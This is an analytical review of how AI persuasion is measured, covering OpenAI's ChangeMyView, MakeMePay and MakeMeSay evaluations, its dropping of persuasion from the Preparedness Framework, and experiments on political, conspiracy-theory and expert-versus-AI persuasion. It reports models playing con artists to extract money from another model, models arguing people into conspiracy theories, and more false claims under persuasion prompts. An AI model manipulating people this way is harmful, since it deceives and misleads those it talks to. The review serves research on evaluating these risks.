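OpenAI placed all of these models at Medium. In September 2024, it concluded that o1-preview and o1-mini wrote arguments roughly as persuasive as human text, but did not outperform "top human writers" and so did not reach High.

The ChangeMyView test can support little of this conclusion, because it measures perceived persuasiveness, while the threshold concerns changes in belief or action. The evaluators weren't the people the replies addressed, and some may already have agreed with a reply's position. A delta at least comes from the person whose opinion the reply was meant to change, but it is a self-report of change and has the problems that Graham and Coppock found. OpenAI couldn't get deltas for its models' replies without posting them on the forum.

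The human comparison in OpenAI's test doesn't match its threshold either. The Medium level refers to op-eds and the High level to a country-wide change agent, but the test compared models with replies by Reddit users and had no separate group of top writers. A model could beat nearly all of these replies and still be less persuasive than a good columnist.

In a second test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages for social media, each written by a different model. o1-preview beat GPT-4o 53.9% of the time, and o1-mini beat it 46.8% of the time. OpenAI noted that the models ranked very similarly on ChangeMyView and took this as a sign that its evaluations were robust. But both tests collect ratings, so they could agree even if ratings were unrelated to changes in belief. A comparison with the opinion experiments from August would have been more informative.

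### What a percentile shows near the top

OpenAI defined "clear superhuman performance" on ChangeMyView as a percentile above 95. In the example above, a model whose replies all got the top grade of 5 would beat nine of the ten human replies and tie with the tenth. Its percentile would be 90 or 95, depending on how ties count, so even a model with perfect grades could not exceed the threshold. Whether this happened in the real test depends on how many human replies got a 5, but any five-point scale has this problem to some degree.

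Percentiles also compress differences between good models. If the grades of the AI and human replies both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the average AI grade and the average human grade in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. A model at the 80th percentile is ahead of the human average by 1.19 standard deviations, and one at the 90th by 1.81. The difference of 0.62 is as large as the one between the 50th and the 67th percentile, yet OpenAI reported the whole range as a single band. Going from 95 to 99 takes as much improvement as going from 50 to 75.

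A high percentile can still show that readers prefer the model's replies to most of a fixed set of human ones, and a drop would be easy to notice. The percentile can't show how much better the model is than the best humans in the set. Direct comparisons between models avoid this limit because the opponent can improve too, but their results are hard to compare over time. In the December results, the unreleased version of o1 without safety measures won 47.1% of its matches with GPT-4o. A month later, OpenAI gave o1's win rate as 53.3%.

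### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

OpenAI's other two tests recorded actions, but only those of another language model. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the mark. OpenAI tells GPT-4o that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally, and tells the other model to manipulate GPT-4o into paying. After 1,000 conversations, OpenAI calculates how often GPT-4o paid and what share of the available $100,000 it gave away.

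In MakeMeSay, one model, the manipulator, is given a codeword such as "crate" and has to get GPT-4o to use it in conversation. GPT-4o isn't told about the game until the end, when it gets the rules and has to guess the codeword. The manipulator wins only if GPT-4o used the word before the manipulator did and then fails to guess it.

The last results come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which appeared two days after the deep research card and no longer included ChangeMyView. The average payment in the table below is the money GPT-4o gave away divided by the number of conversations in which it paid.

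| Model | Conversations with a payment | Share of money | Average payment | MakeMeSay wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 0.1% | $9 | 26% |
| o1-mini | 14.8% | 2.1% | $14 | 48% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 4.6% | $18 | 50% |
| o3-mini | 79% | 9% | $11 | 73% |
| Deep research | 36% | 21% | $58 | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | under 21% | under $37 | 72% |

(The figures for o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini are for versions without safety measures, and deep research played without access to the web.)

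The ranking depends on the measure even within one game. The o3-mini model got a payment more than twice as often as deep research but took less than half as much money. When OpenAI read GPT-4.5's conversations, it found that the model had developed a strategy of asking for only $2 or $3, which explains why it often succeeded but raised less in total than deep research. The payment rate (first column) is the relevant measure for how many people a scammer could fool, and the amount taken (second column) is the relevant one for total loss.

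Deep research was the best model at getting money in MakeMePay but slightly worse than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay. OpenAI had earlier observed that success in MakeMeSay seemed to rise with a model's intelligence. Deep research's mixed results suggest that the two games don't measure one general ability to manipulate.

Some of the scores also reflect both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to try. With its safety measures in place, o1-mini got a payment in only 0.7% of conversations, compared with 14.8% without them. OpenAI said this was primarily because models with safety measures often refused to play the con artist. However, o1 got payments slightly more often with the measures (27%) than without them (24%).

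The games are probably weak evidence about how people respond to persuasion. GPT-4o loses nothing by giving away imaginary money, and OpenAI trained it to be helpful. A thousand conversations measure its behavior with a margin of error of about three percentage points, but they resemble a thousand attempts to persuade one unusual person. MakeMePay also lacks an active control, such as a model that chats about the weather and then asks for a few dollars, so it is unclear how much of the money is due to manipulation. In MakeMeSay, the target only has to say a word, so the game doesn't measure attitude change.

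The games are cheap to run, though, and can reveal tactics worth testing on people. For example, an experiment with real bonuses could easily test whether asking for $2 works better than asking for $50. The scores would be useful if models that did well against GPT-4o also obtained more from human participants. Showing this would require a condition-level correlation across many models, which OpenAI did not report. It described both games as "contextual" evaluations.

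### The removal of persuasion

By February 2025, OpenAI was reconsidering how it tested persuasion because, it wrote, real-world risk also depends on how people personalise persuasive content, spread it widely and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and a grader who reads one Reddit reply experiences neither. OpenAI had warned the previous December that weeks or months of contact with a model might have effects that its evaluations missed. It still rated deep research as Medium, partly because the agent was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign.

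OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the old version on 15 April 2025 and removed persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021, for example) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them require society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would instead handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

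OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. Severity alone does not fully explain the decision, because the 2023 version, which included persuasion, already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm to many people. The other criteria explain it better. Public opinion usually shifts gradually, and people can sometimes reverse the shift. Human propagandists have also long been able to do much of what a persuasive model does, though at a higher cost. To count a risk as measurable, OpenAI required evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and neither a Reddit percentile nor a word game does that.

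OpenAI also left persuasion off its new list of research categories, which is for risks that didn't meet the criteria but needed more work, such as nuclear weapons. Two of those categories still cover parts of persuasion. The one for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, and another includes models that deceive their overseers.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings Institution fellow, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks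 from their guidelines just as their models got closer to posing them.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found the change reasonable. He argued that the risk is vaguer than that of a biological or cyber attack and hard to evaluate before release, so OpenAI could deal with misuse through its terms of service.

The anonymous researcher is right that it is hard to link a test score to a severe harm, but OpenAI had shown with GPT-4o that measuring opinion change before release is feasible. Its ratings and games were weak evidence about the threshold, which justified replacing those tests more than it justified dropping the threshold and, with it, the commitment to hold back a model that reached High. Radsch's objection would also apply to most possible replacements, because an average effect across adult volunteers can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

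OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the framework's four risk categories and includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

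OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, but the framework no longer tracks persuasion. It does track cyberattacks, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in that category. As of December 2026, no persuasion result could lead to a similar announcement, because OpenAI has no such level for persuasion.

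OpenAI's current approach depends more on refusals and monitoring. Some outside evidence on refusals comes from *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, in which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The study measured whether a model would try to persuade, not whether it would succeed. Monitoring can help OpenAI find an account running a propaganda campaign, but without a control group, OpenAI can't tell how many people's minds the campaign changed.

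## Conversations on politics and conspiracy theories

Academic researchers and the UK AI Security Institute kept measuring people's opinions before and after conversations with a model, while OpenAI turned to ratings and games. Much of the evidence that AI can change minds comes from these before-and-after experiments. They mainly show immediate attitude change, although some researchers also asked participants for ratings or contacted them again a month or two later.

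### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. A model then argued for one side of the issue in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the control group instead chatted with a model about topics such as dogs, e-books or working from home.

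In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points relative to the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much changes to a model or its instructions would add to effects of this size.

| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.32 |
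| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

*Post-training* is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, for example to make it a helpful chatbot. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The trend across models suggests that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points. Size did matter among models with the same post-training, with the smallest moving opinions by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion among commercial models, which differ in their post-training.

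Hackenburg and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores the chatbot's possible replies, to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This made a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, where a company can't enforce its safeguards.

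The personalisation result partly addresses the dispute about tailored messages. The 2025 experiments were large enough to detect a small benefit that Hackenburg and Margetts could have missed, and estimated it at 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Some of the models received participants' own explanations of their views, which are much more informative than age and party. None received a personality profile, so Teeny and Matz could still object that this was the wrong kind of tailoring.

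### Facts, and the feeling of having learned something

The most effective of the eight prompts told the model to use facts and evidence. Two strategies from political psychology, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (starting by drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated with participants' final attitudes at .77, but this condition-level correlation is imprecise, with an interval from .09 to .99.

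The number of claims is a poorer guide when comparing models. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". The table shows how three models differed from the August 2024 GPT-4o in the third experiment, with prompts other than the one about facts.

| Model | Extra claims per conversation | Extra agreement with "learned a lot" (0–100) | Extra attitude change (pp) |
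|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Grok-3 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Grok-3 made the most claims, but participants didn't feel that they had learned more from it, and it was not significantly more persuasive than the older GPT-4o. The ratings put the three models in the same order as attitude change did, which is some evidence that ratings track persuasion, but only across three models. Participants also rated a statement about how much they had learned, not how convincing the model was, and they did so after restating their opinion. People who had just moved a slider by 20 points may have inferred from this that they had learned something.

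More persuasive conditions tended to contain more false claims. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims accurate, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product, not the cause of the extra persuasion, because when Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

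The combinations of model, prompt and training that looked most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These effects are large, but participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether anyone would sit through a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot in their own time.

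### Choosing between candidates

People might change their minds more easily about a policy they have rarely thought about than about their preferred candidate for president. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants placed themselves on a 0–100 scale between the two main candidates, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then placed themselves on the scale again. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

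The researchers compared the two groups of voters with each other. After the conversations, the groups' average preferences differed by 2.9 points in the US (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 points in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). These gaps are not treatment effects as defined earlier, because neither group had a neutral conversation. Each gap adds up the work of two chatbots pulling in opposite directions:

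$$\text{gap} = (\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}}) + (\bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}} - \bar{Y}_B)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_A$ and $\bar{Y}_B$ are the final averages in the two groups, and $\bar{Y}_{\text{neutral}}$ is the average that a neutral conversation would have produced. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each had an effect of about 1.4 points in the US and 5 points in Canada and Poland. Voters are probably easier to persuade about policies than about candidates, but comparing the Canadian 10 points directly with the British 8.6 would suggest the opposite.

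As in Britain, the chatbots were less persuasive without facts. When Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in Poland, though the data are also consistent with a drop of several points.

A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more in favour than those who heard the case against it. Voters probably knew less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so a chatbot could give them more new information.

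Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, the share of voters who said they would choose Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after hearing the case for her than after hearing the case for Trump. In Canada, the corresponding gaps were 8.4 points for the Liberal Mark Carney and 9.8 for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. These answers are closer to an election result than a slider rating is, but they are still stated intentions, and the study did not track how participants actually voted.

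### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reported that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video ads from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. However, the estimate for the ads came from older experiments with different participants.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object to such comparisons and test an ad and chatbots in the same experiment. Their two experiments tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people in total. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30–60 second video in favour, some chatted with a model that argued in favour,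 and others watched an unrelated video.

The ad raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average, and each of the four models in this experiment did better than the ad. On the second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the effect of an ad from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave an estimated effect of 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment had newer models but no ads, so the direct comparison with an ad covers only one issue and four of the seven models.

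The comparison also favours the chatbots because they had more time with participants. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, while the ad lasted a minute at most. This doesn't invalidate the result, since the ability to hold someone's attention for longer is part of what makes a chatbot persuasive. But an ad reaches people who never agreed to a political conversation, and it may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

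Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least. Lower in the ranking, the order depended on how the researchers scored the same answers. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was less persuasive than GPT-4.1 on the full five-point scale, but more persuasive when they counted only whether people ended up on the chatbot's side (12.7 against 11.7 points).

Chen and colleagues also reused the facts-and-evidence prompt from the British experiments and found no overall benefit. It slightly helped three of the four models in the first experiment but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The prompt's advantage in Britain may therefore not carry over to other models.

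### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known result in this field. Its 2,190 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed in, using their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo answered with evidence against that particular theory. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs.

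*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, in four studies with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory. The studies had no neutral control group, because people in earlier experiments who discussed an unrelated topic had hardly changed their beliefs.

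In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The two kinds of conversation compare differently depending on the measure.

| Measure | AI argued against | AI argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief change towards the AI's side | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
| Participants who moved at least 40 points | 16% | 7% |
| Strength of the AI's arguments (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.11 |
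| New information (1 to 10) | 5.14 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Average belief changed by about the same amount in both directions (the 1.5-point difference was not significant), but participants rated the AI higher when it had promoted the theory. An evaluator would conclude from the ratings alone that conspiracy theories are easier to spread than to refute, but would conclude the opposite from counting large changes of mind.

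Costello and colleagues suggest that participants rated the chatbots as they did because they had picked theories they found partly credible. A chatbot that argued against the theory was therefore contradicting them, and one that argued for it was agreeing with them. If so, the ratings partly measure how much participants liked hearing that they might be right.

A second study, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, found the same pattern of ratings. However, in one pooled analysis of all four studies, the AI that argued against conspiracies received the higher ratings. The paper's discussion still repeats the original finding. The advantage in ratings is therefore clearest for GPT-4o and may not hold for newer models.

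In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief about as much as before (by 11.0 points), but the increase in belief when it was told to promote a theory fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against it. This seems to conflict with the British finding that false claims add nothing to persuasion, but the results probably differ because the subjects do. A model can find plenty of true facts for either side of a dispute about taxes, but fewer that support a false theory, and a fact-checking model judged 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories false. GPT-4o still increased belief somewhat by presenting true facts without their context.

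### Corrections and mock posts

Before leaving, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have used false information, confirmed that they understood this, and then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. After this correction, belief in the first study fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

This shows that the new beliefs could be reversed, at least within the hour. But the conditions for correcting them were about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, addressed exactly what each person had heard, and included an admission from the researchers that the first chatbot had probably misled them. People persuaded by a propaganda account get none of this. Participants may also have lowered their ratings after reading the admission because they thought they were supposed to.

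The fourth study had 1,272 participants and used four newer models. In a new task, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, but they did not publish the posts. Five language models scored whether each post supported or opposed the theory.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 changed belief in conspiracy theories considerably in both directions. Claude, for example, raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies, and people who talked to it under that instruction believed the theory 14 points less afterward.

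The models changed what people would post about a theory much more when they argued against it than when they argued for it. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than nine points, which is not quite statistically significant, and Gemini had no detectable effect. People who came to think a theory was more likely to be true were, on the whole, not much keener to tell others about it.

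Costello and colleagues think people are more cautious about sharing something that could be false because doing so might damage their reputation. Consistent with this, conversations against a theory changed posts more than conversations for it did, even among participants whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Across individuals, belief change and the change in posting correlated at only .34 to .41.

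A measure based on posts would therefore make these models look much less dangerous than a measure based on beliefs. The right measure depends on the harm in question. Posts affect how far a theory spreads, but someone who privately comes to believe that a vaccine is part of a plot can refuse it without posting about it.

### One and two months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month. These participants had held two conversations, the first on one of ten selected policies and the second on a policy from a much wider set, although some had read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of the first conversation.

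| Treatment | Effect right after (pp) | Effect a month later (pp) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

Right after the treatment, the conversation had changed attitudes by almost three points more than the message, but a month later the two effects were nearly equal. The narrowing is significant (p = .019), although the later effect of the message could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points. Anyone planning a campaign who looked only at immediate attitude change would choose conversations, even though after a month there is little sign that nine minutes of conversation had achieved more than a text that takes about a minute to read.

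In the US election experiment, roughly a third of the effect persisted more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The original gap between people who had heard opposite cases was 2.9 points, so about one point remained.

These follow-ups show that a single conversation can still affect people's answers weeks later. Politeness towards the researchers could explain a changed answer minutes after a chat, but it is less plausible a month later, when many people will have forgotten what they said.

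Two measurements aren't enough to determine how quickly the effect fades after the first month. If it shrank by the same proportion every month, 36% retention after one month would mean 13% after two and less than 1% after five. In the contest between AI and human experts, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, so the decline probably slows down, though the two experiments used different models.

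The 2024 conspiracy study is the outlier because its effect had not visibly declined after two months. Perhaps people keep hearing arguments from both sides about taxes and immigration, but rarely hear a new argument for a conspiracy theory they have just given up. This explanation is a guess, since the participants, models and type of belief all differed between the experiments.

Drop-out makes all of these figures less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated retention only from people who answered both times, and those who don't come back may differ from those who do. Suppose that 70% of participants return, as in the contest with experts, and that they retain 40% of the effect. If the missing 30% had initially changed just as much but kept none of the effect, retention for the whole group would be 0.7 × 40% = 28%. It would be 58% if they had kept all of it, though both extremes are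 unlikely.

A worse problem arises if people drop out of the treatment and control groups for different reasons. People who resented being lectured by a chatbot might ignore the second invitation, while control participants who chatted about dogs would have little reason for resentment. The remaining treatment group would then look more persuaded than the original group was. Researchers can check whether the people who return had similar opinions at the start, but they can't observe the current opinions of those who don't return.

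Dropout hardly matters within a single session. Only 2–4% of participants in the British experiments left between being assigned to a group and giving their final answer. When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds, GPT-4o's effect in the first experiment fell only from 8.43 to 8.15 points. The same assumption would change the result far more if a third of the sample had left.

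None of these follow-ups shows how long people keep a false belief that an AI has talked them into. The 2026 conspiracy study can't show this because the researchers corrected all the participants before they left. To measure this, the researchers would have had to leave hundreds of people misled for a month.

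## AI against expert human persuaders

Most of the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a skilled person would have done as well as the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models against expert humans, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Unusually, they used all four kinds of measure: ratings, immediate attitude change, a real donation and a follow-up months later.

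### The human competitors

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. After a text chat with a partner who argued for the policy, they rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

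The least experienced human persuaders were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The researchers also ran a three-week tournament to find talented amateurs. In it, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and roughly the top tenth were invited to compete against the AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies by vote and were paid to research them for about eight hours each. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and got the topics a week in advance. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

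The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. They moved opinions by about 12.9 points relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
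| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The experienced canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. Part of a canvasser's skill is probably getting a stranger to stop and listen, which they didn't need to do in the experiment. They also had to type, whereas they normally talk.

A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a debater, was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those experiments. These estimates are noisy, since a debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment and an ordinary worker about eight. To allow for this, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the group's average, which also makes it harder for an exceptional persuader to stand out. Without this adjustment, three of the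 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, so there is little sign that any of them was more persuasive than the AI.

The AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. In the first two experiments, people were somewhat more likely to drop out of conversations with a human than with an AI, but the AI remained ahead even under worst-case assumptions about who had dropped out.

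### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. The second experiment tested whether these differences explain the AI's lead and whether the debaters could learn from the AI.

For the second test, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their old conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

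To slow the AI down, the researchers delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of about 51 words. Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day:

$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar{E}-p_t\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length requested on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 50 words and a model averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the model would be asked for (50 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 40 words in the second half. The lengths therefore matched on average, though not message by message.

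With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI did 4.2 points worse with the limits than without them.

The AI doesn't seem to argue better than a well-prepared debater when both write the same amount at the same speed. Differences in length and speed explain its lead, but the lead is still real, since nobody who uses an AI to persuade people has to slow it down. Because the test changed length and speed together, it can't show which matters more.

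The experiment's rules partly caused the human persuaders' slowness. They couldn't copy and paste or start typing while waiting for a reply, which kept AI-generated text out of their messages. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers full of statistics. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words per minute, and people talk several times faster. The AI's lead might therefore be smaller over the phone, but these experiments didn't test this.

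### Did the ratings pick up the cause?

After the conversation, participants rated their partner on seven items. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages changed the ratings as follows:

| Rating of the partner | Change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Strength of arguments | about −11.8 |
| How much the participant learned | about −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
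| Seeming human | +7.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues think this supports the idea that the AI persuades by supplying information, because the two ratings about information fell the most. But they caution that such ratings may reflect "a general sense of having been convinced", which would make them a result of persuasion rather than evidence of its cause.

A rough calculation suggests this can't explain the whole drop. The limits reduced attitude change by 4.2 points. If ratings and attitudes have a similar spread and correlate at about .41, as in the meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, people whose attitudes are 4.2 points lower should rate the arguments only about 4.2 × 0.41 ≈ 1.7 points lower. The actual drop was seven times as large. Participants were probably reacting to something in the conversation itself, such as how much the AI told them.

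Even so, some of the 11.8-point drop may not be about information. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoyment also fell, by about 6.6 points on average, although the limits weren't aimed at either. Part of that drop may be annoyance at waiting a minute and a half for two sentences, and annoyed people may rate everything lower. If the ratings of arguments and learning include the same general reaction, only about five points of their drop are specific to information.

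In the fourth experiment, on charitable donations, the researchers instructed the AI to use one strategy, explaining concretely what a donation achieves. Participants rated the AI above the human canvassers on that strategy and on six others. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the AI's advantage was larger for helping people plan how to give (15.0 points) and for building from small commitments to bigger ones (12.6) than for the strategy in its instructions (10.3). The AI may have used the other six strategies without being told to. But participants who were impressed by the conversation may also have rated it highly on everything, in which case the ratings can't identify which strategy worked.

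People can even rate a model as more persuasive when it changes their opinions less. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants talked to a model that either supported or criticised a proposal. Both supporters and critics of the proposal rated the model that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to the one that disagreed. This is partly a ceiling effect, since participants who already agreed with the model had less room to move towards its position.

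The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so prior agreement can't explain the drop in the slowed-down AI's ratings. The ratings probably reflected a real difference in how much information the AI provided. But its messages shrank from 294 words to about 50, a change much easier to notice than the difference between two good drafts of an advertisement.

### Claims, true and false

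Counting claims tests the information explanation more directly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Across the human groups and AI versions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = .89, a condition-level correlation of about .94), a stronger relationship than in the 2025 British experiments. The relationship also held among the humans alone, but there were only four human groups.

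Hackenburg and colleagues measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts the same. An increase from 12 claims to 37, or about 1.6 doublings, came with 4.2 points of extra attitude change, which is about 2.6 points per doubling.

The tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI doesn't fit this pattern well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so their total must have risen from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the AI should have beaten the debaters by three or four points.

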